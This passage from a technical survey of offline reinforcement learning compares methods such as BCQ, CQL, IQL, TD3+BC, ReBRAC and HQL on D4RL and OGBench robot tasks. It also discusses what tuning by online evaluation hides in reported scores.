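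Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), published in November 2026, decides at every step whether to extend the target. It samples N actions from a model that imitates the data and compares the critic's values for them with its value for the recorded action. If the recorded action scores at least as high as the best sample, a "gate" c opens and the target continues through it. Otherwise, the target stops there. The target is

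Y_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) + γc_{t+1}[Y_{t+1} − Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

where V is the value of the policy's own choice. With c = 0, only the one-step target remains. With c = 1, the target also passes back whatever the rest of the sequence shows about the recorded action.

The gate is a limiting case of importance sampling. The usual probability ratios are hard to compute for many recent robot policies, which can generate actions but don't readily provide their probabilities. Xu and colleagues consider a target policy whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(τQ) times those in the data. The data probabilities then cancel out of the ratio, and as τ grows, the correction becomes a comparison of values. The gate still depends on the critic's ranking of actions, so it can open at the wrong time if that ranking is wrong.

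On the combination lock, Xu and colleagues found that HQL had lower error than both one-step and 64-step learning at every length. They then tested it on six groups of tasks from OGBench, the collection of simulated robot tasks that Park and colleagues also used. Each agent trained for a million steps offline and a million more while collecting new data.

| Method | Mean success after offline training | After online training |
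|---|---|---|
| HQL | 40% | 74% |
| HQL with action chunks | 41% | 81% |
| LQL | 34% | 62% |
| Action chunking alone | 21% | 45% |

The best ordinary multi-step method reached 49% after online training. HQL's offline results, before it collected new data, were much weaker on the longer tasks, with success rates of 1% in a giant maze for a four-legged robot, 10% in the giant humanoid maze and 12% with three cubes. These datasets contained only one to four million transitions, so the results don't show how HQL would perform with a billion.

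Xu and colleagues also used OCBench, a set of robot tasks lasting up to 5,000 steps, introduced in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026). HQL with action chunks reached 82% on eight tasks, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. Each score also came after online training and is based on one run per task.

### Other reasons why longer backups help

HQL's success is hard to attribute to a shorter chain, because its recorded targets on OGBench covered only about 1.3 steps on average. Of those targets, 77% covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. According to Xu and colleagues' formula, that would reduce the accumulated random error by only about 12%. They conclude that choosing which targets to extend matters more than extending them far, since the same method without the gate was the weakest in the comparison.

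Longer backups may also help because they keep the learner closer to the data. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) study an algorithm that averages targets of many lengths, where a larger λ gives longer targets more weight. On a fixed dataset with exact updates, it converges to the values of a policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the target policy otherwise. Kim and Oh use this bias, which most researchers consider unwanted, to make the values depend less on actions that the data don't contain.

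The same change also speeds up learning. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 460 rounds, but only about 48 with λ set to 0.9. When longer targets improve an offline agent on a narrow dataset, the gain could therefore come from less accumulated error, faster learning or fewer unrecorded actions in the targets. In the combination lock, it can't come from fewer unrecorded actions, because the data contain every action.

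Action chunks can help even without value learning. Park and Levine trained imitation policies on an endless stream of new demonstrations for two OCBench tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that chose 25 at once did much better. The data was unlimited and there was no critic, so neither overfitting nor errors in value estimates can explain the difference. Choosing less often may give mistakes fewer chances to build up, or the demonstrations may depend on earlier events that the current state doesn't reveal. Offline agents that use chunks probably benefit from the same effect, so we can't conclude from their higher scores alone that one-step backups were at fault.

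## What the repairs show about the causes

Several families of offline algorithms now outperform the policies that collected their data. Each family changes a different part of ordinary off-policy learning, so each also tests a suspected cause of the difficulty. These tests rarely isolate a single cause, because most repairs change more than one thing at once.

Most of the scores below come from D4RL, which normalises returns so that a random policy scores 0. On its running tasks, a SAC agent that collected its own data scores 100.

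### Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues followed their diagnosis of extrapolation error with a direct remedy. In a table, their batch-constrained update is ordinary Q-learning with a restricted maximum:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], over actions a′ that the batch contains in state s′

In the earlier one-state example, the data contained only "stay", and an initial value of 20 for the unrecorded action "leave" misled the learner. The restricted maximum excludes "leave", so "stay" converges to its correct value of 10 whatever the initial values. In a deterministic environment, the update provably finds the best policy that uses only state-action pairs in the batch. The proof assumes that every recorded next state either ends the episode or is also the start of another recorded transition. From any state in the batch, the resulting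 policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data.

With continuous actions, hardly any action occurs twice, so BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) trains a generative model to produce actions like the recorded ones. It samples several, shifts each slightly in the direction that raises its estimated value, and takes the one with the highest estimate. This amounts to imitation with one sample and no shift, and to Q-learning with unlimited samples and shifts. BCQ's value estimates stayed stable in the Hopper tests where DDPG's did not, and its policies matched or beat the ones that had collected the data. When the data came from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, BCQ clearly beat the noisy expert, while imitation and DDPG did poorly.

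Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ's constraint too strict. If the data come from a policy that acts uniformly at random, staying close to its action probabilities means acting randomly, even though the data show what every action does. Their algorithm, BEAR, lets the learned policy give any probability to an action that the behaviour policy took often enough. It enforces this approximately by limiting a statistical distance between small samples of actions from the two policies. BEAR learned from random, mediocre and near-optimal data, whereas BCQ failed on random data and did little better than imitation on mediocre data. BEAR's performance still deteriorated in some long runs.

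Their error bound shows why every constraint involves a trade-off. One term grows as the permitted policies move further from the data, and another grows as the constraint excludes better policies.

A much simpler constraint turned out to work about as well. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left TD3's critic alone and added one term to the actor's objective:

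maximise E[ λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

Here a is the recorded action and λ sets the weight on the critic's value estimate. Apart from rescaling the states, this is the only change TD3+BC makes to TD3. BC stands for behavioural cloning, or plain imitation. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023), TD3+BC scored 89 on HalfCheetah medium-expert data. Offline SAC's return of −56 on an earlier version of that data corresponds to a score of about 2.

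Loosening the constraint brings the failure back. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained TD3+BC on nine D4RL running datasets with different weights on the critic's value in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*.

| Weight on the critic's value | Average score | Combinations of task and weight scoring below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 66.6 | 0% |
| 3 to 20 | 41.9 | 28% |
| 20 to 80 | 19.3 | 67% |

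The datasets and the critic's update rule were the same throughout, so the looser constraint must be responsible, but it's harder to say how. Staying near the data keeps unrecorded actions out of the targets, makes the learning closer to on-policy, and keeps the finished policy in familiar states, so the result is compatible with almost every account of the failure.

Policy constraints work badly when the recorded behaviour is poor. Yue and colleagues tested Diffusion-QL, which combines a cloning term with a more expressive policy, on AntMaze. In this task, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. With a weak constraint, the agent made some progress before its value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. With a constraint 20 times as strong, its score stayed at zero because the recorded behaviour doesn't lead out of the maze.

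Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* that a uniform constraint is too conservative when a dataset mixes contributors of widely differing skill, because it also pulls the policy toward the worst of them. In their tests, algorithms could lose much of their performance when the mixture changed or the recorded behaviour became less random. Common summary statistics of the datasets often did not show the difference.

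### Lowering the values of doubtful actions

CQL (conservative Q-learning) leaves the policy free and changes the critic. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

α E[ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over all actions. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty mainly lowers the highest values and raises the value of the recorded action. In the earlier example with one recorded and one unrecorded action, a strong enough penalty pushes Q₂ below Q₁. The maximum then selects the recorded action, and Q₁ returns toward zero.

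The penalty thus substitutes for trying the actions missing from the data, but unlike a real trial, it can't separate the good ones from the bad.

Tarasov and colleagues report average scores of 73.6 for CQL and 70.3 for TD3+BC on 18 running datasets, though they took the CQL figure from another study. The two methods make very different changes but score similarly, so where a method intervenes may matter less than whether it discourages unrecorded actions at all.

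But CQL's penalty accounts for only part of its performance. CQL also used a different network and actor learning rate than SAC, pretrained the actor by imitation, removed SAC's entropy bonus from the targets, and picked the best of several sampled actions during evaluation. When Fujimoto and Gu removed these changes, performance dropped sharply on many datasets.

Ensembles are another form of pessimism, in which the learner trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate. The critics should agree where they have data and disagree where they extrapolate, so using the minimum lowers doubtful values most. The minimum of several noisy estimates is biased downward, just as the maximum is biased upward, and adding critics strengthens the downward bias. Critics trained on the same transitions share many errors, which weakens this protection. In a comparison by Yue and colleagues, the ensemble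 method MSG averaged 74.4 on AntMaze, against 16.4 for TD3+BC, but MSG needed a carefully chosen ensemble for each task.

### Learning values only from recorded actions

IQL (implicit Q-learning) avoids asking the critic about unrecorded actions during training. It learns a state value V(s) alongside Q(s, a), and the target for Q is r + γV(s′). To train V, it uses a lopsided squared error:

loss = |τ − 1(x < 0)| x², with x = Q(s, a) − V(s)

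The indicator 1(x < 0) equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, the loss penalizes underestimates increasingly more than overestimates, so V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action.

For example, suppose two actions, worth 0 and 10, appear equally often in the data for a state. With τ = 0.9, V is 9. If the good action makes up only a tenth of the data, V falls to 5. IQL can therefore miss much of the value of a good action that is rare in the data.

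The mazes provide the clearest evidence for this repair. After Tarasov and colleagues tuned both methods by the same procedure, IQL averaged 58.3 on AntMaze and TD3+BC averaged 28.7. In the two largest mazes, TD3+BC scored zero and IQL scored about 35. On the running tasks, IQL's advantage was less than three points.

Their own method, ReBRAC, makes it doubtful that unrecorded actions have to stay out of the targets. ReBRAC extends TD3+BC with deeper networks, layer normalisation and a second penalty, this time in the critic's target:

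r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − β(a′ − â′)² ]

Here a′ is the policy's action and â′ is the recorded one. ReBRAC also raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 in the mazes. Its critic still bootstraps from actions that may not be in the data, yet it averaged 76.8 on AntMaze, well above IQL. Avoiding such actions, as IQL does, is therefore not the only way to learn long tasks.

Errors in a critic trained this way can still make a policy fail. Choi and colleagues compared two ways of training policies on IQL critics. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, policies that followed the critic's gradient failed at a setting where policies that only reweighted the recorded actions kept high returns. The policy's actions never entered the critic's targets, so the errors could not compound. The critic's values for unrecorded actions were unreliable, as in the Atari tests with regression on returns.

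### Improving the policy only once

Ordinary actor-critic learning alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) do each only once. They learn the action values of the behaviour policy, which needs no off-policy evaluation, then find a better policy under a constraint. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), this single round is the main difference from IQL. IQL also queries only recorded actions, but it aims for optimal values, so improvements accumulate over many steps.

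Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three training schedules using the same code and the same kind of constraint. The first improved the policy once, the second completed several full rounds of evaluation and improvement, and the third alternated single gradient steps of each, as DDPG and SAC do. The table averages each schedule's scores over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

| Data | One improvement | Several full rounds | Alternating gradient steps |
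|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Repeated improvement hurt performance on the two better kinds of data. The iterative runs often began to learn and then crashed unless the constraint was strong, in which case all three schedules performed about the same.

This result doesn't show that bootstrapping is at fault, because the one-step method bootstraps too. It avoids two other things: evaluating policies that didn't collect the data, and optimising again and again against estimates from the same data. A short derivation shows why the second is dangerous. Let ε(s, a) be the amount by which the learned values violate the Bellman equation at a given pair. If these errors are roughly the same for every policy, they act as extra rewards:

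estimated Q^π(s, a) = true Q^π(s, a) + E[ Σ γᵗ ε(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Each policy improvement step moves the policy toward state-action pairs whose values are greatly overestimated, which are most common where the dataset has few samples. The next evaluation step then includes more of this overestimated value, and the policy moves further in the same direction.

One experiment tested separately for two sources of critic error: the policy's movement away from the data, and the reuse of the same data and critic. It took policies from various stages of an iterative HalfCheetah run and trained new critics for them from scratch, on separate data from the same behaviour policy. The new critics' squared errors also tended to grow as the policies moved away from the data, so evaluation had become harder. But the new critics didn't share the original critic's bias toward overestimation. That bias came from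 reusing the same data and critic, because the policy had adapted to their particular errors.

Repeated improvement works better than a single step on random data, because the data cover many actions, which keeps the errors small, and because the values of a random policy are a poor guide to what a good policy could achieve. But when the researchers mixed random HalfCheetah data with data from the partly trained policy, a surprisingly small share of the better data was enough for the one-step method to win.

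The iterative algorithm in the one-step study also lacked common stabilisers such as a second critic. ReBRAC, which improves its policy continually, averaged 83.4 on the same three "partly trained" datasets, compared with 74.8 for the one-step method. These scores come from different studies, but they suggest that repeated improvement causes much of the harm only when little else limits the errors.

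### The 2026 study of "one step"

Choi and colleagues use "one step" differently. They count TD3+BC as one step because its actor is kept near a single reference, the recorded actions, even though training updates the actor many times. They compared it with chains of up to four actors, in which the first actor is kept near the data and each later one near its predecessor. Only the last actor acts in the environment, and the critic's targets always use the first.

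In the middle range of the sweep above, TD3+BC averaged 41.9 and chains of four actors averaged 79.9. Roughly three quarters of this gain comes from a stronger constraint rather than from the extra steps. The total weight on the critic is split evenly over the chain, so the first actor is in effect TD3+BC with a constraint four times as strong, and the last actor scored only about nine points higher than the first. Anchoring the later actors to the first one instead of to their predecessors made less than a point of difference on average.

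The chain uses separate actors to supply the targets and to act, two jobs that a single actor has to combine. In a smaller test, the first actor stayed closer to the recorded next actions than TD3+BC's actor did, while the last one moved further away. The policy that supplies the targets may therefore need a tighter constraint than the policy that acts. Even the chain stopped working at the loosest settings, where four-actor chains averaged 41.4 and, over part of that range, the last actor was no better than the first.

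### Changing how the network generalises

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the signals in each layer of the critic and divides the result by their standard deviation. It doesn't change the policy, the data or the form of the targets. Yue and colleagues found that each update then affected the training point most and more distant points less. In the two-action example, this lowers κ, the amount the unrecorded action's value rises for each unit added to the recorded action's value.

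One experiment compared layer normalisation with other techniques on Walker2d medium-expert data, using TD3 without a policy constraint or a delayed target network. Layer normalisation kept both the values and the eigenvalue that predicts divergence under control. Weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the signals, reduced the divergence. Dropout and weight decay, two standard treatments for overfitting, made little difference, which is further evidence that overfitting wasn't the cause.

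The hardest test used the random 1% samples of nine running datasets on which every offline method had diverged. Expert-level performance on all nine tasks would total about 900 points.

| Method | Total score with 1% of the data | With layer normalisation added |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 50 | 300 |
| TD3+BC | 70 | 228 |

With the complete datasets, where these methods already worked, normalisation changed little.

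Unseen actions aren't enough to cause divergence. In the Walker2d test, the policy could still choose them, and the values stayed stable. Divergence also requires the network to generalise in a way that makes the targets rise as fast as the estimates.

They can still cause wrong values. In the two-action example, lowering κ stops the divergence but leaves the recorded action overvalued. The scores are consistent with this, since 300 points over nine tasks is only 33 per task. Normalisation made the critics usable, but it couldn't replace the missing 99% of the data.

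Stable values after normalisation don't prove that self-excitation caused the original divergence, because normalisation fixes the size of the signals reaching the critic's last layer and so would restrain runaway values from almost any source. The eigenvalue measurements make self-excitation the more likely explanation, because they changed along with the values. An online test also supports it. SAC without a delayed target network stayed near zero on Hopper and Walker2d, but with layer normalisation it did as well as ordinary SAC.

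### Getting a good policy out of the values

Once the values are stable, the learner still has to turn them into a policy. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, argue that this step often limits performance more than value learning does. They ran 15,488 experiments on eight environments, separately varying how much data the critic and the policy received. They trained every critic independently of the policy, so they could use the same critic with several methods of extracting a policy.

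Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions but gives each a weight of exp(α(Q − V)), so better actions count for more. Gradient extraction, as in TD3+BC, moves the policy toward actions with higher estimated values, while a cloning term keeps it close to the recorded actions. A third approach samples actions from an imitation model and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The table shows results for critics that learned either the behaviour policy's values or IQL's approximation to the optimal ones. Scores are comparable only within a task.

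| Task | Critic | Weighted imitation | Gradient plus cloning | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AntMaze | Behaviour values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large AntMaze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Walker, exploratory data | Behaviour values | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | Behaviour values | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |

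On the walker, replacing weighted imitation with gradient extraction roughly doubled the score, while changing the critic hardly mattered. Gradient extraction was at least about as good as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. In the maze, no extraction method produced a good policy from the behaviour policy's values. The maze is also where one-step learning fails most clearly, because the agent has to combine parts of many unsuccessful trajectories to reach a distant goal.

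Weighted imitation can only average recorded actions. It also wastes data, because an action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². A few transitions can then dominate training, and the policy overfits to them.

The other problem is that the policy meets new states when it runs. Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six tasks, continued training them online, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many of the tasks, online training improved the agent's actions only in states it visited itself, and not in states from the dataset, whether or not it had trained on them. Accuracy in the visited states was the best predictor of the agent's return. This supports Ostrovski and colleagues' explanation of the tandem effect, that small errors lead a passive agent into unfamiliar states.

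Better coverage helped, even when it came from noisier and therefore worse behaviour. So did a small correction while the policy was running:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

One repair shifts the policy's action in each state toward actions that the frozen critic rates more highly. This improved results on many tasks, so the critic must have contained useful information about those states that the policy had not learned.

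These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence of exploding values. They come from critics that a policy can't corrupt, so they describe what limits offline learning after a repair, not what happens to unmodified DQN or SAC on a fixed dataset. Value learning can become the obstacle again on longer tasks, where shortening the chain of backups sometimes brought large gains.

### How current methods compare with imitation and online learning

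The scores Tarasov and colleagues collected in 2023 are still a useful overview of the main families of methods. They tuned TD3+BC, IQL and ReBRAC themselves and took the scores for cloning and CQL from other papers.

| Tasks | Cloning | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots, 18 datasets | – | 70.3 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | – | 28.7 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 76.8 |
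| Robot hand, 12 datasets | 36.7 | 49.9 | 40.3 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Robot hand without expert data, 8 datasets | 11.7 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 20.8 | 25.5 |

Offline learning usually beats cloning when the data are mediocre but cover the task. On data from partly trained running robots, cloning averaged 54.0 in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, about 21 points below their one-step method. With expert data, the advantage can disappear. When a robot hand learned to hammer from an expert, cloning scored 125.6, TD3+BC 117.0 and CQL 86.7. With human demonstrations of the same task, no method scored above 5.

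Whether offline agents match online training depends mostly on the data. ReBRAC scored between 101 and 112 on the three medium-expert datasets, slightly above the online SAC agent, whose score is set to 100. With replay buffers from partly trained agents, it scored 51 on HalfCheetah, 77 on Walker2d and 98 on Hopper, and with random data it always scored below 30.

Newer methods mostly keep the same basic design. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (Liang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes actor-critic learning with a cloning term as one of the best-performing frameworks on D4RL, and adds a policy that can represent more complicated mixtures of behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline.

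Recent benchmarks with longer tasks leave more room for improvement. On the long OGBench tasks, plain cloning rarely succeeded, and even HQL, the strongest recent method on those tasks, improved substantially after further training with new data.

### What tuning by online evaluation hides

Nearly all these scores depend on tests that an offline user couldn't run. Brandfonbrener and colleagues state that they tuned a small set of hyperparameters in the environment, as is usual in this field. The choice can decide the result. In the sweep by Choi and colleagues, TD3+BC scores about 40 when averaged over every weight, compared with 67 in the range that suits it. Someone with only a dataset has no simple way to find that range.

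Choosing when to stop training makes an equally large difference. The original results for Diffusion-QL used its best score at any point in training, which averaged 75.4 over the six mazes. When Yue and colleagues reran the code and averaged the last ten checkpoints, the score was 29.6. In one medium-sized maze it fell from 79.8 to zero. With layer normalisation, the best score was 87.4 and the average of the last ten checkpoints was 80.8, so the repair's main benefit in these mazes was to stop the policy collapsing after it had learned the task.

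Tarasov and colleagues chose settings using four random seeds, then reported results from the final checkpoints of ten new seeds. This prevented them from picking lucky runs, but they still had to use the environment to choose the settings.

Average scores also hide how erratic a finished policy can be. Fujimoto and Gu compared each policy's worst episode with its average. Policies trained online with TD3 were consistent, but every offline method they examined, including their own, produced policies that sometimes did far worse than usual. Performance also changed a lot between evaluations near the end of training. This variation matters because a real user would have to rely on one policy from one run and couldn't average over ten seeds and a hundred episodes, as a benchmark can.
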